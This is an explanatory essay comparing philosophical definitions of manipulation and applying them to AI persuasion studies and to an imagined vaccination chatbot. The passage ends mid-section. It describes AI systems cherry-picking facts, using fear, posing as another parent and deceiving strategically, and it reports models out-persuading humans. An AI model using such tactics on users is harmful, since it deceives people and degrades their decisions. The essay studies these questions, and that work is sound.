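# Persuasion and manipulation by AI: where the line falls, and what advertising and public-health messaging show about it

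## Persuasion, manipulation and why the line matters for AI

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. Advertisers, teachers, doctors and politicians all practise it, usually without anyone objecting. People do object to manipulation, which is persuasion that works by bypassing or corrupting a person's judgment. Philosophers and lawyers were arguing about where persuasion becomes manipulation long before chatbots existed.

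Conversational AI has made the argument more pressing because it is very good at persuading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in all, in which leading language models competed against human persuaders in text chats. The humans included professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, with cash prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. On British policy questions, the models moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. Somebody has to decide which uses of this ability to welcome and which to stop, usually by asking whether a use is persuasion or manipulation.

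### Kinds of influence

Suppose Anna wants her brother to give up smoking. She could show him the figures on lung cancer and let him weigh them. That is rational persuasion, which means offering someone relevant reasons and evidence. Or she could keep sighing that he is breaking their mother's heart until he gives in to escape the guilt. Most people would call that manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail.

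Anna could also tell her brother, falsely, that his doctor rang about a worrying scan. This would be deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief. Writers on AI commonly treat it as a special case of manipulation. If she threatened to throw him out of the flat, she would be using coercion, which changes what he does by a threat or by removing the acceptable alternatives, and need not change his mind about smoking. Or she could move the ashtray from the kitchen table to a shelf in the hall. This would be a nudge, a term that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made popular in 2008 for a change in how options are presented that steers a choice without removing options or much altering their cost.

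Anna's aim is good and stays the same throughout; only her method changes. The methods also overlap. Some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die, although both statements give the same fact. Philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who deliberately picks the first wording manipulates the patient or only nudges them, and defenders of the surgeon point out that some wording has to come first. Most real attempts at influence mix methods. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session.

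The word "persuasion" has two uses. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, use it only for rational influence, so nothing can be both persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues use it more widely, to cover both rational influence and manipulation. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, also prefer the wide sense, for a practical reason. A person or model instructed to change someone's mind will probably use a mixture of fair and unfair means, and researchers need a word for the mixture. The wide sense is the better one to keep, although readers then can't tell from the statement "AI is persuasive" alone whether the methods were fair.

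The word "deliberately" in the definition of deception is hard to apply to a language model, because researchers dispute whether a model has beliefs or intentions. Jones and Bergen avoid this problem by counting any output that induces false beliefs as deception. They reserve the term "strategic deception" for a system that misleads selectively, when instructions or rewards favour it. Often a simpler solution is to look for the intention in the company or agency that wrote the chatbot's instructions.

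This vocabulary doesn't settle hard cases. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey that over 100 experts helped guide, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) draw the usual contrast between manipulation and rational persuasion but concede that, in practice, "this distinction is contentious." Specialists have no agreed test for when fair influence becomes harmful. For example, the survey's table of "model manipulation capabilities" includes an experiment in which conversations with a model lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, with a note that this is arguably beneficial persuasion.

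### Wrong, dangerous, illegal

Part of the disagreement comes from running three questions together. Is this influence wrong? Is this ability dangerous? Should this conduct be illegal?

The Save the Children result is a good test because the questions about wrongdoing, danger and law can have different answers. Whether the influence was wrong depends on whether what the AI told the donors was true and whether it leaned on their guilt, not on how much it raised. If every message was honest and informative, few people would see a wrong. The ability could still be dangerous, since a system that can persuade strangers to give money to a real charity can presumably do the same for a fake one. That danger would not justify banning effective appeals for donations, because a ban would hit every honest charity and the fake one is already committing fraud. Anna's guilt trip, by contrast, is arguably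 wrong, but it poses no danger to anyone outside the family and is not something a legislature should regulate.

The first question also has two parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls identification and evaluation. Identification concerns how to tell which influences are manipulative, and evaluation concerns when and why manipulation is wrong. A person can consistently hold that the surgeon manipulates the patient and is right to do so.

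Philosophers have mostly worked on the first question. Developers have taken up the second, and *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind now has an exploratory capability threshold for harmful manipulation. Legislators are responsible for the third, and the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

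A test of persuasion is easily mistaken for a test of manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on risks from leading models, gives "persuasion and manipulation" a single definition. Unfair and non-transparent means appear in it only after the word "especially", so they aren't required, and the test doesn't check for them. It counts a significant shift in opinion as success. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 98.8% of the time. This is some evidence of their ability to change opinions, but it cannot show manipulation, because a teacher who corrects a pupil's mistake would pass the same test.

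### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two ways influence can harm someone. Process harm is the wrong done by the method, whether or not it works. Outcome harm is the damage done by the resulting belief or action.

On their account, rational persuasion does no process harm, but it can still end badly. In their example, someone is persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal and cannot know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Manipulation always does some process harm, even when it fails or turns out well. Even if Anna's guilt trip works and her brother lives to ninety, she has still treated him as something to be steered. Philosophers call such a wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against the act but other considerations can outweigh it.

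Popular accounts tend to merge the harm of a manipulative method with the harm of a bad result. King contrasts a model that helps someone make a good health decision by giving them facts with a model that uses fear to push someone into a bad one. These cases are easy to agree on because the method and result are both good in the first and both bad in the second. People disagree about the two cases this contrast leaves out, where honest facts lead to harm or fear leads to a good decision.

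The distinction is useful to developers because, before releasing a model, they can observe what it says but can only estimate how it will affect the people it talks to. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore measure both propensity and efficacy. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative techniques, and it serves as a proxy for process harm. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change after contact with the model, compared with a control group, and it serves as a proxy for outcome harm. Efficacy is a loose proxy because a change of belief harms someone only if the new belief is bad for them, and researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm in order to measure it.

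### How a persuasion experiment works

Nearly all the numbers in this field come from one experimental design. Participants first rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agree with a statement or how likely they are to do something. Researchers then randomly assign each person either to talk with the AI or to join a control group, which gets something else or nothing. Everyone then gives the rating again. The effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings, usually adjusted for participants' first ratings.

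*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear example. HPV, the human papillomavirus, causes cervical and other cancers, and the vaccine prevents about 90% of HPV-associated cancers. The researchers recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children had not had the vaccine, or who were unsure whether they had. On average, the parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating their children within a year at 27 out of 100. One group saw no message, and a second read government health material for at least three minutes. The other two groups chatted for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. It wrote at its usual length for one group and in short conversational messages for the other.

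Afterwards, the parents who had talked with the standard chatbot averaged 40.1 and those who had seen nothing averaged 26.7, a raw gap of 13.5 points. After adjusting for the chatbot group's slightly higher starting average and for parents who dropped out, the estimated effect is 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.6 to 16.7. The estimated effect of the short-message chatbot is 8.4 points.

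A percentage point here is a point on the rating scale, so an effect of 12 does not mean that 12% of parents changed their minds. All of them may have moved a little, or a few may have moved a long way.

Random assignment lets the researchers credit the difference to the conversation. If parents had chosen whether to chat, those who did might have been more willing to begin with. Random assignment protects less well against this problem when more people drop out of some groups than others. Here, 72 parents in the two chatbot groups started the session but never gave a final rating, compared with 20 in the other two groups. Sehgal and colleagues corrected for this statistically, which helps, but no correction can recover what the missing parents would have answered.

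The measured effect of a chatbot depends on what the control group sees. The standard chatbot gained 12.1 points over no message, but had no detectable gain over the government's written material. That estimate favoured the written page by 1.4 points, well within the margin of error. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," one of the researchers remarks in Scheffler's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with an AI about a neutral subject, which removes any effect of merely chatting. Akbulut and colleagues used information cards that favoured one side.

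A change in ratings also does not necessarily mean a change in behaviour. In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, neither chatbot had an effect distinguishable from zero after 45 days, the written material still had a modest one, and no group reported significantly more vaccinations than the parents who had seen nothing. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports a larger trial in China that did find a change in behaviour. Parents of girls aged 12 to 15 had access to a vaccine chatbot for two weeks, and 7.1% had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, against 1.8% of parents with usual care. The two trials do not contradict each other, because two weeks of access is much more exposure than three minutes, and usual care is a weaker comparison than a well-made leaflet.

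The design cannot detect the chatbot's method, so a shift of 12 points looks the same in the data whether the chatbot used evidence or lies.

### The vaccination conversation

An imaginary case helps to test the rival definitions. A parent who is unsure whether to have a child vaccinated, say against HPV, asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot answers in one of four ways.

- **Version A** gives balanced facts: what the vaccine prevents and how well, the common side effects, the rare serious ones, and how sure anyone is of each.
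- **Version B** gives many facts, all of them true, and all chosen because they favour the vaccine.
- **Version C** tells the true story of a young mother who died of cervical cancer, in enough detail to frighten.
- **Version D** gives true facts about the vaccine, but the bot poses as another parent who once had the same doubts.

The sponsor, which wrote the instructions and pays for the bot, is either a public health agency or a company that sells the vaccine. Everything said about the vaccine and the disease is true in all four versions. The only falsehood is in version D, and it is about who is speaking.

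The real chatbots were less clear-cut. Sehgal and colleagues instructed theirs to acknowledge the parent's concerns, correct mistaken beliefs with factual information and persuade the parent of the vaccine's benefits. A clinician checked 50 of the more evidence-heavy replies and found them all accurate. In a sample conversation, the bot listed side effects when the parent asked about them, which is somewhat like A, but its instructions to persuade were closer to B. It also opened by mentioning "many parents I've spoken with", which slightly resembles D.

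El-Sayed and colleagues list each departure from A among the means by which AI persuades, under the names cherry-picking, fearmongering and misrepresentation of identity. But the name alone is not enough to decide whether a particular message is manipulative. A true story about a disease can frighten people because the disease is frightening, and Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as an example of where there may be no clear line between persuasion and manipulation.

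The sponsor may matter as well. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes a persuader who sincerely and reasonably believes the conclusion but leaves out a true fact for fear that the listener will draw the wrong lesson from it. A health agency running version B could fit that description. A seller who leaves out the same fact to protect sales would not, even though the parent would read the same words.

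## What makes influence manipulative

A health agency and a vaccine seller could send a parent the same words for different reasons. Whether that difference can turn fair persuasion into manipulation depends on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers have debated since at least the 1970s. They mostly test definitions against cases. A good definition should include what nearly everyone calls manipulative, such as Iago's campaign to make Othello jealous, and exclude what nearly everyone finds innocent, such as dressing up for a job interview. This evidence is limited because people's intuitions about cases differ. *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) compares the task to interpreting a play. A reading has to fit the text, and the best reading that fits is the one that makes the most sense of it.

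### Between persuasion and coercion

An early model puts rational persuasion at one end of a line, coercion at the other and manipulation in between. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp used it to criticise advertising in 1984, and Ruth Faden, Beauchamp and Nancy King applied it to medical consent in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their example of a doctor who makes clear to a patient that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course but takes it to stay on good terms. This falls between persuasion and coercion because the doctor neither persuaded the patient with reasons nor made refusal overwhelmingly hard.

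The model fits nagging, sulking and peer pressure, which all make it harder to say no. It also explains why manipulation seems to come in degrees. But plenty of influence that is neither argument nor threat isn't manipulation either, such as dressing up for an interview. Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* (2024) uses that example to argue that placing an influence in the grey area between the two tells us very little about it. People also disagree about what counts as an argument or a threat, so the limits of the grey area are unsettled.

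If manipulation is defined as pressure that falls between persuasion and coercion, the definition leaves out trickery. Iago manipulates Othello by deceiving him, without putting any pressure on him. Defenders can answer that pressure is only one way to manipulate, and most of the philosophers who wrote about it claimed no more than that. In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as working either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers both kinds of case, but it doesn't explain why people call both lying and nagging manipulation.

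### Getting round reason

Liars and nags might both bypass the other person's reason. But if manipulation had to bypass reason completely, very little would count. A subliminal message that made cinema-goers buy a drink without any conscious thought would count, if subliminal messages worked as well as people imagine. A guilt trip usually wouldn't, because its target deliberates, often at length. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would include too much, such as a photograph of a smoker's lungs that tells the viewer nothing new, and most appeals to imagine how somebody else feels.

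Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit reason rather than bypass it, by making a person's efforts to act on good reasons go wrong. Iago fits this account well, since the handkerchief he plants works only because Othello draws a conclusion from it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is hard to say which reasons count: those the person actually has, those the person would recognise, or moral reasons too.

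Sunstein's approach is looser. In 2016 he called an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. In his 2025 book he considers eight related definitions. The broadest covers influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". For law and policy he prefers a definition that requires an intention to affect thought or action and excludes lies and deception.

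One of Sunstein's examples is a doctor who says that a drug will halve a patient's yearly risk of a stroke. This is true, but the risk falls only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and the doctor knows that a patient who heard those figures might turn the drug down. Sunstein counts this as mildly manipulative, though perhaps justified if it saves enough lives. He doesn't object to telling people truthfully what most of their neighbours do, because a reflective person can use that information. He is also fairly relaxed about an official who says that people will lose $1,000 a year by wasting energy, when "gain $1,000 by saving it" would be equally true. But he does object to banks that used "Don't lose" in the same way to sell expensive overdraft cover. These verdicts are sensible, but they depend heavily on the word "respect", which two people could apply differently.

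Some decisions don't call for much deliberation. Sunstein describes a teenager who cries because her mother isn't coming to the school play. If the tears are real, they show the mother how much the play matters, and there may be no manipulation. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, uses this point against Sunstein's 2016 account, arguing that people often have good reasons for unreflective feelings and actions, so a failure to engage reflection can't be what makes an influence manipulative. Sunstein concedes much of this in his book, where he says that no single definition covers every kind of manipulation and that even his preferred one is a bit too broad. Talking down to an adult, for example, shows little respect for their ability to deliberate but doesn't necessarily manipulate them.

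### Faulty states of mind

If the teenager is faking, her mother feels guilt that the situation doesn't warrant. In 1996, Robert Noggle used this idea to define manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that hardly matters to the choice. Iago produces all of these faults in Othello. The definition also distinguishes between frightening messages, because making someone afraid of a danger they have underestimated improves their state of mind, while terrifying them about a trivial danger makes it worse.

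Philosophers disagree about which standard determines what counts as a fault. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's own standards, so Werner (2024) calls it influencer-centred in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. Lying works in a similar way, since a person who sincerely repeats a falsehood isn't lying. A drawback is that a campaigner who terrifies parents about a safe vaccine does not manipulate them if the campaigner is also terrified of it. Jason Hanna and Sunstein prefer an objective standard, on which the campaigner can manipulate without knowing it. An objective standard is also easier to apply to a chatbot, whose convictions are hard to establish.

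Nagging and open peer pressure are hard to explain on both versions. A boy who smokes because he believes his friends will otherwise drop him may be right. Noggle answers this in his 2025 book with what he calls the Mistake Account, which locates the boy's mistake in his choice. He acts against his own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia, by giving his friends' disapproval more weight than he thinks it deserves. On this account, trickery and pressure both work by inducing mistakes.

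Probably not all pressure works like this. A parent who buys a phone to end a month of nagging may have made a reasonable trade, but the nagging still looks manipulative. Sunstein has a different worry, that manipulators sometimes prevent mistakes. He allows that the two accounts would be closer if reaching a decision in a bad way counted as a mistake in itself.

Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition keeps the idea of falling short but adds that the shortfall must be of a kind that is typically, or in the particular context probably, against the target's self-interest. Her example of flirting shows why the idea of falling short is useful. Flirting seldom appeals to reason, but it need not be manipulative if the feelings it produces are warranted, whereas someone who flirts only to get a favour is manipulating.

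The condition about self-interest is harder to defend. Sunstein replies that people can be manipulated into giving up cigarettes and be much better off, as Anna's brother was when he stopped smoking to escape her guilt trip. Because Barnhill's condition includes the word "typically", it could still cover this case if guilt trips usually work against people's interests. But then whether Anna manipulated her brother depends on how broadly one describes her tactic. Guilt trips in general may be bad for people even if guilt trips by worried sisters about smoking are typically good for them.

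### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentional and covert influence on someone's decisions that targets and exploits weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. This definition clearly distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, which usually happen in the open. It also explains why people feel tricked when they discover they have been manipulated.

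In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents that described how the company could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements. If a company did, a girl who saw a diet advertisement when she felt worthless would have no way to know why it had appeared then.

Guilt trips are the obvious problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk discusses Barnhill's example of Mike, who doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels. Janice can see exactly what he is doing. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum suspect that people like Mike are trying to hide their strategy and failing. They argue that an influence becomes an ordinary part of the decision once the target knows about it, so strictly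 speaking Mike has only attempted to manipulate Janice.

Klenk's best argument against requiring manipulation to stay hidden doesn't depend on Janice. Suppose a car salesman flatters a buyer's pride. Under that requirement, whether he manipulated the buyer depends on how alert the buyer was, although he did the same thing either way. The requirement also gives governments a reason to educate the victims and leave the salesmen alone. Requiring only an attempt at concealment would avoid both problems, but Mike still wouldn't count as manipulative if he never tried to conceal anything.

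Other philosophers say that only the manipulator's purpose has to be hidden. Iago hides his purpose, but a teenager who nags for a phone does not.

### Careless influence

Klenk's own definition has two conditions. A person manipulates another if they

1. aim to get the other to do, think or feel something by some method, and
2. disregard whether that method reveals to the other any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

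Klenk explains that a manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons to the other person. Mike probably cares whether Janice has reasons to stay at home, but he is careless about whether a weekend of guilt will reveal them to her. The definition doesn't require concealment, harm or a bad motive, so a parent who distracts a toddler from a tantrum may meet it. Klenk accepts this because he treats manipulation as a neutral term and leaves the question of when careless influence is wrong to moral theory.

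Under Klenk's definition, using a machine built to persuade can be manipulative even when it gives people good evidence. A company might test thousands of sales messages and find that accurate summaries of good studies sell the most. If it uses them for that reason alone, and would have used horoscopes had those sold better, it acts manipulatively, even though every customer gets good evidence and is free to weigh it. Some readers will take this as a refutation. Klenk can partly answer them, because his definition covers only what the manipulator does and leaves open what it takes for the customer to have been manipulated. Customers also have reason to know the company's motive, since it will switch to horoscopes as soon as they sell better.

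### A family of cases

After so many counterexamples, some philosophers have given up on an exact definition. Cohen's *Manipulation* (2025) treats manipulation as a cluster concept, with several criteria, none of them necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen's criteria include getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological weaknesses, a lack of transparency, unwanted effects on the target and departure from what people would expect in the situation. The metaphor of operating a person like a machine ties the cluster together. The more of these features an influence has, and the more strongly it has them, the closer it comes to a clear case of manipulation.

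This approach handles guilt trips and hidden advertisements equally well, but it gives up any sharp boundary, which makes rules harder to write. Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence people object to and whether that feature is a problem, rather than whether the influence is manipulation. Sunstein likewise thinks that a law can work with an approximate definition of the forms worth regulating.

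### Must it be hidden, harmful or intended?

Whether manipulation must have any one feature is an easier question than how to define it. Klenk uses a case from Moti Gorin that counts heavily against requiring concealment. Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion, and Wilson is a recovering alcoholic. Adams openly tries to make her relapse by drinking in front of her, offering her drinks and describing the pleasures of being drunk. Wilson relapses and loses the promotion. Unlike Janice's cancelled holiday, this is a serious harm, so the case can't be dismissed as too mild to count.

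Benevolent manipulation is the hard case for the view that manipulation must harm its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He leaves her better off and helps her keep to her own decision. Yet he still seems to have manipulated her, and an honest conversation seems better if it would have worked. So manipulation doesn't need a harmful outcome, although one can argue that the method itself did her some wrong.

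Intention is harder to drop as a requirement for manipulation. Kate Manne describes Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and that seems to be their point, but Joan doesn't consciously intend it. If that meant she wasn't manipulative, small children and habitual manipulators wouldn't be either. Marcia Baron's weaker requirement fits better. She requires only that manipulators want to get their way and are reckless about how they do it, even if they are unaware of this. Joan's case shows that manipulation doesn't need a conscious plan, but because she still wants something from her relatives, it doesn't show that something with no wants at all can manipulate.

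### Systems without human intentions

A company might set an algorithm to try out different messages and notifications and keep whatever makes people buy more. The algorithm may end up with tactics that nobody chose, but that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

On one view, an AI system's influence is manipulative if its designer or deployer intends to manipulate people. If a vaccine seller instructs a chatbot to frighten parents, the seller is manipulating them through the chatbot, just as it could through a leaflet. This view doesn't cover a case where the seller asked only for more sales and the system found the frightening messages by itself. It can be extended to include negligence, so that a system also manipulates when its designer took too little care to prevent it. Cardiff University describes problematic influence of this sort as unintentional but not accidental.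 The company didn't ask for frightening messages, but it built a system to search for whatever increased sales and didn't check what the system found.

Another answer is to redefine intention as something researchers can look for in a machine. Jones and Bergen describe attempts to define it by a system's behaviour or training. A language model may produce persuasive text because its training data contained examples, because developers rewarded it for persuading people, or because it learned what usually follows an instruction to persuade. Researchers can study these causes without settling whether the model has a mind.

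Jones and Bergen cite Carroll and colleagues (2023) for this approach. El-Sayed and colleagues report that Carroll's group identified four marks of manipulation by AI: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. For a sales chatbot, one would ask whether its training or use rewards it for changing customers' minds, whether it behaves as if it were trying to, whether customers can tell, and whether they end up worse off. Given the work of Adams and Irving, covertness and harm are better treated as warning signs than as requirements. Incentives are the most useful addition, because developers can often find out what they have rewarded even when they can't say what a model intends.

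Functional accounts are based on a message's likely effect on the reader, regardless of intent. They are the easiest to apply, but they can lose Jones and Bergen's distinction between strategic deception and random error. An invented statistic may frighten a parent just as much whether it is strategic or random, but only a system that misleads selectively is likely to keep doing so where it is advantageous.

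Some philosophers say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence is "manipulation-like". This distinction makes little difference to the parent. It matters more for blame, which requires a person or company that intended the influence or should have prevented it. A researcher comparing two models before release doesn't need to blame anyone, so a functional account is enough.

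### Always wrong, or sometimes innocent?

Hardly any philosopher thinks manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The usual counterexample is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city. If an interrogator could locate the bomb by playing on the terrorist's guilt, few people would object.

A more common view is that manipulation is always *pro tanto* wrong, even when something outweighs the wrong. On this view, the interrogator would do better to get the answer honestly if that were possible. A weaker view is that manipulation is only presumed to be wrong, and that some situations cancel the presumption completely. A conjuror who misdirects an audience has nothing to regret, and neither does a footballer who feints to fool an opponent. Baron combines the two views, holding that manipulation isn't wrong at all in some settings and that in the rest it is wrong unless something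 outweighs it. This is the most plausible position, because it explains both why the conjuror is innocent and why there is slight unease about Irving.

Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, goes further and denies that manipulation is inherently wrong or even inherently bad. None of the features usually said to make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. Cohen also calls manipulation a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other where rational persuasion would fail or backfire. A host who quietly puts an insecure guest at ease, without giving the guest any reason to feel secure, is being kind.

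Part of this disagreement is about what counts as manipulation. Cohen includes many harmless influences, and by that definition much manipulation is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people normally use the word to criticise. But even if philosophers agreed on which cases count, they would still disagree about why the bad ones are bad.

Many say that manipulation undermines autonomy, meaning a person's ability to run their own life. Sarah Buss objects that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that manipulators usually rely on this. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues against Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum that a manipulated person can be fully autonomous. It concludes that anyone who says a technology reduces autonomy needs evidence and can't infer it from the definition of manipulation.

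Claudia Mills argues that manipulation is wrong because of the manipulator's attitude toward reasons. Manipulators use reasons to move people, and will use a bad reason as readily as a good one if it works. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, accepts that manipulators treat people somewhat like machines but denies that this always shows disrespect. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is not wrong in itself, but only when it infringes some other right. For her view to hold, every clear case of wrongful manipulation must infringe such a right, and it isn't obvious which right Mike infringed when he made Janice feel guilty.

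The dispute is unresolved. De Marco and Davies announced in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert* a debate between Noggle and Cohen for September 2026, with replies from four other philosophers in March 2027. The outcome affects how to interpret a count of manipulative techniques in a chatbot's messages. If manipulation is always *pro tanto* wrong, each instance needs a justification, even in a good cause, but if Cohen is right, the count alone doesn't show that anything bad has happened.

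### The definition that Google DeepMind adopted

Developers can't wait for philosophers to agree. Google DeepMind adopted the definition by El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked there. It is often called mechanism-based, because the authors go on to list the psychological mechanisms by which AI can persuade people. It applies to a model's outputs, which are manipulative if they meet three conditions:

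1. The model produces and communicates them in a way that is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. They do so "by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information". Heuristics are mental shortcuts, and cognitive biases are the predictable errors that come from relying on them.
3. They do so in ways likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making.

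The word "likely" avoids the problem of intent, because neither the model nor its developer has to mean anything by the output. The output doesn't have to succeed either, so an evaluator can call a message manipulative before any user has read it.

The paper's three conditions don't require concealment either, even though Daniel Susser, one of its authors, helped write the best-known definition of manipulation as hidden influence. The paper quotes that earlier definition with approval and mentions Klenk's counterexamples in a footnote, but its own conditions leave out the word "covertly", so an openly manipulative chatbot can meet them.

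The definition agrees with the philosophers who think that manipulation damages reasoning. Its third condition is close to Sunstein's idea of respect for deliberation, and misrepresenting information is similar to what Noggle says about faulty beliefs. El-Sayed and colleagues also accept that emotion has a proper place in rational thought, so an emotional message isn't automatically manipulative. The definition covers pressure less well, because nagging need not misrepresent anything and it's unclear which cognitive bias it exploits. They say elsewhere in the paper that taking advantage of someone's emotions can be manipulation, but an evaluator who applied the three conditions strictly might miss a chatbot that wears people down.

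The paper's view that manipulation always does some process harm conflicts with Cohen's position and with Baron's view that the wrong sometimes disappears completely. The paper's view is a reasonable precaution for a company, because a developer can rarely tell in advance whether a conversation is one of the innocent exceptions. But it is still a moral assumption that measuring a model's outputs can't confirm.

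### Verdicts on the vaccination conversation

In the example of the imaginary parent from the last section, which versions of the conversation count as manipulative depends heavily on the definition chosen. The verdicts below come from applying each account to the four versions. The philosophers themselves have not judged this case, and some would surely disagree with the verdicts.

| Is it manipulation? | A: balanced facts | B: favourable facts | C: frightening story | D: false identity |
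|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuum (Beauchamp) | No | No, because it offers reasons | Yes, if fear does the persuading | Yes, if the pose does the persuading |
| Pressure | No | No | Only if it shames or badgers the parent | No |
| Respect for deliberation (Sunstein) | No | Yes, if the missing facts would matter to the decision | Only if the story crowds out deliberation | Yes on the broad version; on the version for law, it is deception instead |
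| Faulty states of mind (Noggle, 1996) | No | Yes, if the sponsor thinks the resulting picture is wrong | Yes, if the sponsor thinks the fear is excessive | Yes |
| Faulty states of mind, against self-interest (Barnhill) | No | Only if such selection tends to work against people's interests | Only if such stories tend to | Only if such poses tend to |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | No | Yes, if the parent can't easily tell that the facts are one-sided | Usually not, because the appeal to fear is open | Yes |
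| Carelessness (Klenk) | Only if the sponsor would have used anything that worked | The same | The same | Yes, because the pose reveals no reason to vaccinate |
| Cluster (Cohen) | Hardly | To some degree | To some degree | To a high degree |
| Mechanisms (El-Sayed and colleagues) | No | Yes, if the selection misrepresents the evidence and is likely to degrade the decision | Yes, if it exploits a bias and is likely to degrade the decision | Yes, if the pose is likely to degrade the decision |

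Version A is not manipulative on any account except possibly Klenk's, which could count even balanced facts as manipulative if the sponsor chose them only because they sell. Version D fares worst, although it isn't manipulative on a pure pressure account and Barnhill's condition might excuse it. If a definition doesn't cover a bot that pretends to be a mother with the same doubts, that is a good reason to look for another definition.

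Whether version C is manipulative depends largely on whether the fear matches the danger. Cervical cancer does kill young women, so the story may give a parent who had never thought about it a more accurate sense of the risk. But a single vivid death can also make a rare event seem common. Sunstein raises this concern about doctors who begin "I had a patient who died when", and thinks the example may be manipulative if it serves to bypass the patient's judgement. Giving the parent the actual risk alongside the story would make C much easier to defend.

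The accounts differ most on version B, which selects what evidence to reveal, a practice economists model as Bayesian persuasion. On Noggle's and Klenk's accounts, the verdict depends on what the sponsor believes or cares about. A health agency that sincerely thinks its selection gives parents the right picture could pass Noggle's test, while a seller who used the same words knowing that the picture was lopsided would fail it. Sunstein and El-Sayed and colleagues judge the selection by its effect on the parent's decision, so the sponsor's sincerity doesn't excuse a misleading picture. On the hidden-influence account, the verdict depends on whether the parent is aware of the influence. A line at the top saying that the bot's job is to argue for the vaccine would probably make B non-manipulative on that account, whoever paid for it. On Klenk's account, the line would change nothing unless the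 sponsor also cared whether parents saw good reasons.

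## Can persuasion with facts be manipulative?

A persuader who relies on facts can still choose which ones to give, and the listener often can't tell which of the "facts" are true. This is a problem for the simple rule that persuasion is fair if it relies on facts and evidence, and suspect if it relies on fear, flattery or pressure. The rule is appealing because facts give people something to weigh. Many people would use it to conclude that Version B of the vaccination chatbot is fair, since it gives only true facts, but whether Version B counts as manipulative still depends on which definition is used.

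### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) work out exactly how far a persuader can get by choosing which evidence to gather. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants only to reach the right verdict. Both start out believing there is a 30% chance of guilt, and the judge will convict if that estimate reaches 50%. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result honestly.

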